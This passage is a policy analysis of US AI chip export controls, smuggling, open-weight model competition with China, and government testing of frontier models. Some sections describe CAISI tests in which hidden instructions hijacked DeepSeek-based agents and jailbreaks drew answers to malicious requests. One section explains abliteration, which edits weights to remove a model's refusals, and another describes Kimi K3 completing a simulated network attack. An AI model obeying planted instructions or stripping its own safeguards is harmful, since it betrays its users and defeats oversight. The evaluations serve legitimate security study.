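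It can make sense to restrict chipmaking machines while selling the chips. A country that can't make good chips has to keep buying them, which helps American companies hold the Chinese market. But this weakens the most common argument for the sales, that China will use its own chips if America refuses. The better the controls on machines work, the fewer chips Huawei can make, so China loses more when Washington turns down a sale.

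### What the rules measure

The main measure in the American rules is total processing performance (TPP). It is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China. Less powerful chips can need one too if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, because otherwise a company could get around the limit by selling several small chips in place of a big one. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, which for the H20 is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. At that density the license requirement starts at a TPP of 2,400, but at a density of 3.2 it would start at 1,600. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below 2,400 in TPP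 and 3.2 in density.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 12,032 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8.0 |

The H20 is a weak chip as measured by TPP. The 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, scores about five times as high, and the H200 nearly seven times. The H20 compares better on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. Its bandwidth is 25% higher than the 910C's and only 17% lower than the H200's.

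### Why memory bandwidth matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the whole model and can write at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user. The limit is about 69 for the H200 and 46 for the 910C. The arithmetic for each token, roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 less than a millisecond, so its processor is idle most of the time and a faster one would hardly help.

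Training is different because the chip works on thousands of tokens at once. It can use each parameter many times after reading it, so processing speed becomes the limit, and the H200 can be several times as fast as the H20. Processing speed also matters more when a company serves many users together, because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for several users. The single-user figures therefore somewhat understate the H200's advantage.

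In March 2025, Anthropic asked the administration to restrict exports of the H20. It conceded that the chip was worse than Nvidia's H100 for initial training, but said that the H20 excelled at generating text, which had become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and the training process then strengthens whatever produced the good ones. A chip that generates text quickly therefore helps a developer build a better model as well as run it.

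This is the best reason to count the H20 as advanced despite its low TPP. Anthropic had a commercial interest in keeping chips from Chinese competitors, but its technical point was sound, and the administration at first seemed to agree.

### From the H20 ban to a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data). Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

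The administration reversed the decision in July, during trade talks. Lutnick linked the reversal to an agreement on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. The agreement had little to do with who is ahead in AI, so linking the two suggests that officials saw the chips partly as something to trade.

In August, Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that he had first asked for 20%. AMD agreed to the same terms for its MI308 chip. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control law forbids fees for license applications. It was also hard to justify on security grounds, because a payment to the Treasury would not reduce any danger from selling the H20 to China, and Nvidia shouldn't have needed a license to sell a harmless chip.

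Few sales followed, this time because of opposition from Beijing. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia at the end of July to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter in which the April restriction took effect to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

The regulators cited American proposals to put tracking features in exported chips. The White House had suggested location checks to enforce export controls, but the idea also gave Beijing a reason to tell customers that American chips were unsafe. An administration that wants Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia has to weigh this drawback against the benefit of catching smugglers.

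### The H200 decision

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) traces the next change to Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025. Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced line, Blackwell. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said it would consider license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

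The new rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, while the B200 exceeds them. For each chip, the total processing power a company sends to China can't exceed half of what it sells to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips before export. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so testing them in America also lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff, which looks less like a tax on exports.

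Supporters of the H20 sales could say that Huawei already made a chip with a much higher TPP than the H20. That argument didn't work for the H200, which beats Huawei's 910C by about 32% in processing and 50% in bandwidth. Its supporters had to argue that selling Chinese companies a better chip than they could get at home was good for the United States.

### The case for selling

In the market-share view, Nvidia protects its position in other countries by continuing to sell chips in China. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, its set of programming tools. If Chinese developers have to switch to Huawei's tools, they will find the faults and help fix them. The models they give away to the rest of the world may then run best on Huawei's hardware.

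Sales also pay for research. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion, which was 13% of its total revenue and more than it spent on research and development. Chinese orders that go to Huawei instead help fund Huawei's next chip. Sacks argued in July 2025 that Washington should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a less capable product.

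Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said American companies should be able to compete abroad with older generations of technology if the government allows it, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Two days earlier he had given House investigators a five-page statement that also argued against tighter controls. He conceded that there should be limits, which is the source of the headline *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

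The argument about research money is weaker when chips are scarce. ABC News reports that chip factories, packaging plants and memory suppliers have struggled to keep up with demand for AI. A chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to a Chinese company may therefore have another buyer, possibly an American one. In 2025 some senators tried to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but Congress dropped the proposal from that year's defense bill.

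The software argument is harder to dismiss, because nobody can easily measure how much each sale slows down Huawei. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying American chips, which is some evidence for the argument. They would have had less reason to do so if the chips did nothing to hold back Chinese chipmakers.

### The case against selling

Opponents reply that China's AI industry is mainly short of advanced chips and that the sales ease the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C AI chips in 2026.

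*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary written during the congressional hearings, puts US-approved sales to China at nearly 900,000 advanced chips. If all of them were H200s, they would have about twice the total processing power of the 600,000 chips Huawei planned to make. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese military. A license only permits a sale, so fewer chips may have reached China.

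On the day the White House published the plan, Anthropic praised much of it but objected to the H20 decision. It argued that the chips would make up for China's shortage and that selling them would not divert the Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance. The evidence supports the second point fairly well. Beijing had been subsidizing chipmakers for more than a decade, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 soon after Washington allowed sales again. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

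Chinese companies seem keener on American chips than their government is. In November 2026 some were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity outside China because they feared that Washington was about to tighten the rules, according to AsiaOne's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report. So Beijing could let companies use American chips until domestic production can meet their needs, then tell them to stop. In that case Nvidia would benefit from the sales for a few years, but they would not create lasting dependence.

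Hawks and safety advocates both oppose the sales, though for partly different reasons. Hawks worry most about the Chinese armed forces and about losing the lead. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, rejected the market-share view when he opened the December hearing, saying, "The race is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met a single American who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI technology against the United States.

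Many safety advocates argue that if Chinese developers are far behind, American companies can delay a dangerous model without losing first place, and the two governments have longer to agree on limits. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei, whose company makes both kinds of argument, compared the chip sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is too strong, since most AI chips do ordinary commercial work. American companies might not use a longer lead to be more careful, since they have mostly been racing one another.

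### Smuggling and the Megaspeed inquiry

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China through 2025, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls*. That was roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, which implies a total equivalent to about 2 million H100s. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so 900,000 H200s would add about 45%.

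The smuggling supports one argument on each side of the debate over sales. Buyers who pay smugglers and risk punishment must want American chips badly, and presumably can't get enough good Chinese ones, which fits the claim that China is short of chips. But if so many smuggled chips reach China, a ban on legal sales achieves less than its supporters hope.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that handled at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia shipments. The Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry into whether the chips ended up in China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Jensen Huang told the House that to the best of his knowledge the company did not divert any chips. Stanciuc reports that Blackwell chips turned up in late November 2026 at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive.

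American officials suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November after reports that he had been in a relationship with her. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, citing "input from senior levels of the United States government", and Trump said he had felt strongly that Jensen Huang should return. The company has also set up a board committee to oversee national security and export compliance, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

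Jensen Huang conceded to the Senate that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer manufacturers, and that the company had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. Mollman and Feldman also report that Nvidia has deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to identify and locate its chips. The system is close to what the White House suggested in the plan, but Huang warned that some customers and countries might not accept it.

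A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but Republicans in Congress criticized Huang. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). Moolenaar said the affair "shines a whole new light" on Huang's opposition to export controls (Mollenkamp, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*, 2026).

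The Megaspeed affair makes Huang's arguments for selling the H200 neither stronger nor weaker. The New York Times found a more relevant case, in which the Commerce Department had cleared H200 sales to New Matrix, a Chinese company with an empty registered address and ties to a sanctioned investment fund. Case-by-case review works only if officials can find out who the buyer is, and here they apparently missed obvious warning signs.

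The administration has been consistent about Blackwell chips, but its policy on the chips just below them has shifted. Within nine months, it restricted the H20, allowed it, and then allowed the much more powerful H200. A White House spokesman told Newsweek that the administration had been "very consistent" in wanting the most advanced chips to go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies".

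### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies can use AI chips remotely without importing them. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides a quarter of China's AI computing power.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026, which also introduced the licenses for Malaysia and four other countries, is meant to close this gap. A company now needs a license to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s, far fewer than developers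 use to train a frontier model.

The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between them. Data centers that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". The law firm calls some of the bureau's claims about whether past arrangements were legal "contestable", so lawsuits are likely if the bureau acts on them.

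The rule's main weakness is that it regulates the shipping of chips but not their rental. It depends on the exporter knowing whom a foreign data center will serve. Huang described the difficulty when a senator asked him about the users of rented chips, saying "obviously they're not my customers".

How the administration treats renting chips to Chinese developers is also a good indication of whether it puts market share or the capability lead first. Renting is almost ideal for market share, because the developers keep using American hardware, which stays outside China, and Washington can end their access. But it is about as bad for the capability lead as selling the chips. The administration moved toward prioritizing the lead when it restricted renting, though it still allowed H200 sales.

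There are signs of disagreement inside the administration. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. An agency would not normally say that others had written its regulation. China Money Network mentions reports that Bessent and Lutnick differed over chip exports, and AsiaOne reports that White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out. Lawmakers had criticized Lutnick over the Commerce Department's oversight of Nvidia and the administration's refusal to put dozens of Chinese companies on a trade blacklist.

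### The bills in Congress

Lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports by mid-November 2026:

| Bill | What it would do |
| --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track the location of advanced AI chips |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China |
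| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centers |

Two of the bills would turn ideas from the plan into law. The Chip Security Act would require the location checks that the White House wanted to explore, and the Match Act would pressure allies in much the way the plan recommended. A third bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would fill the gap in the November rule by regulating the rental itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026.

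The details of the Chip Security Act may matter more than its purpose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Periodic inspections would satisfy that requirement, even if the chips contained no location technology. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back into place or hide the evidence. The bill does not rule out surprise inspections, so a determined department could fix this itself.

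In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export control measures into the annual defense bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD had lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt also urged his old colleagues to leave the measures out to protect the American chip industry.

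The Megaspeed affair made that much harder. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus" for limiting China's access to advanced chips. Robert Lighthizer, the trade representative in Trump's first term, called on Congress to investigate Nvidia's compliance and the department's enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *Lighthizer Urges Congress to Probe Nvidia and U.S. Chip Controls* (2026).

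*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, reports that Scott, whose approval the negotiators still needed, agreed on 3 December to add three chip bills to the defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law, but its leaders had not yet released the final text. Trump had already kept Blackwell out of his deals with China. The ban would stop him from allowing those sales later, but it would not cover the H200.

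## Open-weight models

The White House wrote in the plan that open models could become world standards in academic research and some areas of business, and "for that reason, they also have geostrategic value". It wanted America to have "leading open models founded on American values". This applies the market-share view of the race to models that are free to download.

The plan also gave reasons unrelated to a race. A startup that builds on an open model does not depend on one supplier. A bank or government agency can run the model on its own servers without sending sensitive data to anyone. Researchers often need a model's weights (its trained parameters) to do rigorous experiments.

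### Why a government might want companies to give models away

A company that gives away a model loses some potential revenue. A government that cares more about influence may still benefit, because a free model can spread quickly. Developers write tools for it and adapt it for hospitals or law firms, and the adapted versions keep much of the original's behavior, including how its maker trained it to respond to political questions. If the model runs best on Nvidia's chips, its popularity also helps sell those chips.

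This argument is weak because open models give the country that made them very little control. A German manufacturer running an American open model on its own servers pays no fee and sends no data to the United States, and Washington can't cut it off. A government that wants leverage over foreign customers would get more if they rented a closed model instead. Open models can still influence habits and technical standards, but developers can change models fairly easily.

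The plan's measures were modest. The White House left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and recommended only a "supportive environment". It wanted a financial market in computing power and an expansion of the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to companies' computers, models and data. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, would bring people together to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The White House did not recommend paying to train open models.

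In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. About half of the money was federal.

### How DeepSeek changed the politics

Before 2025, the usual worry in Washington about open models was that they gave China access to American technology. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce the ban once someone had the files. Moolenaar and other House members had already proposed letting the Commerce Department control exports of AI models. The Biden administration was more cautious about such controls, and its January 2025 export rule on model weights exempted open models.

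DeepSeek released R1 that month. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model, anyone could download it, and DeepSeek had reported very low training costs for the model it was built on. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Trump called the release a wake-up call, and Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. According to Just Security, Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

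*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) finds that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. It uses ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The United States was therefore already behind when the White House called for "leading" American open models.

### American open models since July 2025

Two weeks after the White House published the plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since 2019. Altman had announced the project in March, so the plan didn't cause it. Other American releases included the Nemotron 3 family from Nvidia, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute, and Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines Lab.

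Chinese developers have mostly released larger open models than American developers. The Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) article *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) describes a report on the first seven months of 2026 by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Each month's largest Chinese model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, the largest original American model had fewer than 130 billion. The largest in the other two months were Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Inkling, with 952 billion.

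Most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters were modified versions of Chinese models. Many were only compressed copies or conversions for particular chips, so this is less bad for the United States than it sounds. Chipmakers can profit from popular free models from any country, and Nvidia and AMD each uploaded more than 200 models in 2026, often to demonstrate their hardware.

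The larger Chinese models have also scored higher in tests. In late 2025, CAISI compared OpenAI's gpt-oss with Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi scored higher on seven of eight benchmarks. On a benchmark of real software problems, Kimi solved 56.2% and gpt-oss solved 42.6%. OpenAI's model was three months older, and it was much smaller, which made it cheaper to run.

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, was probably the most capable open model in the world when it came out in June. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 on tests of hacking ability. According to Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), American open models had generally not matched Kimi K3's size or popularity with developers by late August.

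### Downloads, use and money

Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, around the time the White House published the plan. The Chinese lead then grew from 23 million downloads at the start of August to 428 million seven months later, by Lambert and Brand's count.

The apparent size of the Chinese lead depends on what is counted. The table adds two figures to Lambert and Brand's. *China is winning the open source AI race*, from daily.dev, gives a share of all Hugging Face downloads. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, covers use through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, including closed ones.

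| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of all Hugging Face downloads (daily.dev) | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Tokens processed through OpenRouter (Chu) | 5 to 11 October 2026 | 86.74 trillion | 18.97 trillion |

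Alibaba accounts for most downloads of Chinese models. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of its Qwen models in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an August article from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated software test may download the same small model every day. Among Hugging Face models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of historical downloads, and Qwen offers many small models. American models do better in some larger sizes. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, about six times as many as the runner-up.

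The OpenRouter figures measure use more directly, but they leave out customers who buy straight from OpenAI or Anthropic. Chu also assigns about 66 trillion of the week's 172 trillion tokens to neither country.

American companies are far ahead in what businesses pay for. According to figures Nolan reports from Ramp, which handles corporate spending, Anthropic had 43.5% of the business market in July 2026 and OpenAI had 39.7%. Only 6.1% of businesses buying AI paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp's customers are a limited sample, but the gap between spending and downloads is large enough to affect Sacks's test of winning 80% of the market, which American companies could pass on revenue but fail badly on downloads.

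Some American businesses now build products on Chinese models. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen for document review it had previously done with Anthropic's Claude. Harvey, a legal technology company backed by OpenAI, built a model on Kimi K3 and said it outperformed the best American models on complex legal tasks. An open model can also earn its developer money through hosting. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model and wanted up to 30% of the revenue.

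### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The White House wanted CAISI to assess the capabilities and security of Chinese models as well as their censorship. These are five of the evaluations that followed:

| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | Main result on capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
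| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model yet, behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (hacking only) | July 2026 | Leading American models for hacking | Finished 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack, against 28.5 |

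CAISI uses a method from school testing to estimate how many months a model is behind. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI then found that American models had reached DeepSeek's level about eight months earlier.

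The security results were worst for the early DeepSeek models. In its 2025 tests, CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working with, to see whether the agents would follow them instead of doing the user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to do so as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, though it still answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.

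On censorship, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, but 7% in English. The three evaluations from 2026 have no results on censorship, although it was one of the first things the White House asked CAISI to test.

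Relative costs changed too. In 2025 CAISI found an American model that cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks.

#### How far to trust the results

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI attributes the difference to its use of benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported, some of them private. There is good reason to prefer CAISI's estimate, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen and CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. But outsiders can't check a private test, and much of the gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 Pro scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, and it was also far behind on hacking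 and abstract puzzles. CAISI estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. On the three mathematics tests the two models were within three points, so the eight-month estimate averages very different gaps.

The safeguard tests are a less equal comparison. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers, but it tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with those companies' extra filters in place. The results show what a business would get if it installed GLM-5.2 without adding protection, but not whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because the filters may account for part of the difference.

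Politics affected how the administration presented the first evaluation. Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The key findings support a warning about using DeepSeek's agents without protection, but they do not include a backdoor or evidence that a downloaded model secretly sends data to China.

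### Weights that nobody can recall

Safety advocates object that a developer can't recall a model after releasing its weights. If someone finds a dangerous use for a closed model, its developer can add a filter, ban the user or shut the model down. The developer of an open model can't do any of this once thousands of people have copied the weights.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. One technique, abliteration, compares the model's internal activity when it refuses a request with its activity when it answers one, to find a pattern associated with refusing. The user then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern, and it stops refusing most requests. This takes far less computing power than training a model. CAISI warned that its jailbreak results show only how easily people can misuse a model through prompts, so they understate what someone with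 the weights could do.

The freedom to modify an open model can also be useful. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, then released the new version. A competent customer can remove the censorship from a Chinese open model, but a determined criminal can also remove its safeguards.

Kimi K3 shows why the objection is becoming more serious. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. It completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of browser exploit, which leading American models managed on about half the tasks.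 Moonshot planned to release the weights within four days of the assessment. A month earlier, the Trump administration had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models, but it had no comparable way to cut off access to Kimi K3.

Accelerationists reply that American restraint won't keep such models out of circulation if Chinese companies release them. They add that defenders need strong models too, and that open ones let a hospital look for security flaws in its own software without asking a company for permission. Closed models also let a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology.

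The reply is convincing for an American model no better than the Chinese ones already available, since releasing it adds little danger, but much weaker for a frontier model. If the best Chinese open models are six to eight months behind, publishing the weights of the best American model would give criminals and foreign armies its abilities that much sooner. American companies have mostly kept their best models closed. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it fell short of the company's "high" risk level. The plan does not call on developers to run such a test before they release weights.

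### Beat Chinese models or deny American ones?

China hawks disagree about open models because openness helps America compete for users but makes it impossible to deny China the technology.

Those who want to compete worry about how China uses its own models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other. Cheap models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics and robots, which produce real-world data that foreign competitors can't easily match. But this process doesn't depend on anyone outside China downloading Chinese models, so a popular American alternative would do little to stop it.

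The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more concerned about Chinese models spreading abroad. According to a Chinese translation of its report *Red Lines*, which Huxiu (虎嗅网) published as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Chinese models can cost as little as one-seventeenth the price of American equivalents. The think tank wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, so a 72-hour assessment would probably have to be much narrower.

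Other hawks would rather stop the exchange of AI technology with China. Days after DeepSeek released R1, Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Read broadly, the bill would have stopped Americans from downloading DeepSeek's models and from publishing their own where Chinese users could get them.

For now, China has little to gain from American open models that are less capable than its own, so the case for withholding them is weaker than it was in 2024. That case would become stronger again if the White House got the "leading open models" it wanted.

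Keeping weights closed doesn't prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Kratsios warned in April 2026 that distillation let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. Some details look careless, such as the inclusion of GPT-5 among the models it says DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, since OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original versions of both.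 The agencies advised American companies to share intelligence and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

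## Government testing of the most capable models

The White House wanted fewer rules for AI companies, but it wanted the government to know what their models could do. The AI Action Plan said the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI was to work with developers to test frontier models for these risks. Other proposals dealt with research into how models work, preparations for AI failures and the theft of AI companies' technology.

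### How the race justified safety work

The White House argued that testing American models gives early warning about foreign ones, because adversaries will probably catch up soon. In 2026 CAISI found the best Chinese open models roughly six to eight months behind American ones, which suggests how much warning testing could give. If testers discover in January that an American model can break into the controls of a water plant, utilities may have until summer to prepare before anyone can download a model that does the same. But they have no time to prepare if criminals can already get past the American model's safeguards.

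This argument supports measuring what American models can do, but officials can't use it to decide whether to restrict them. An official could accept all of it and still let a company release a dangerous model after the test.

The White House cited military need to justify research on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability means working out from a model's internal calculations why it gave a particular answer. Control means keeping an AI system within limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness is how well a system works when someone deliberately feeds it misleading input. The White House wrote that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output, which makes AI hard to predict and to use where lives are at stake. For example, an officer can't rely on software to identify enemy vehicles if a few stickers might make it mistake a bus for a tank.

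The plan's main answer was a research program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for flaws in AI systems. Safety advocates want much the same research because they fear losing control of AI, so they and government officials can support the same budget. But they might disagree about publishing the results. A safety advocate would want Chinese developers to adopt a good method for controlling AI, while an official who saw it as a military advantage might classify it.

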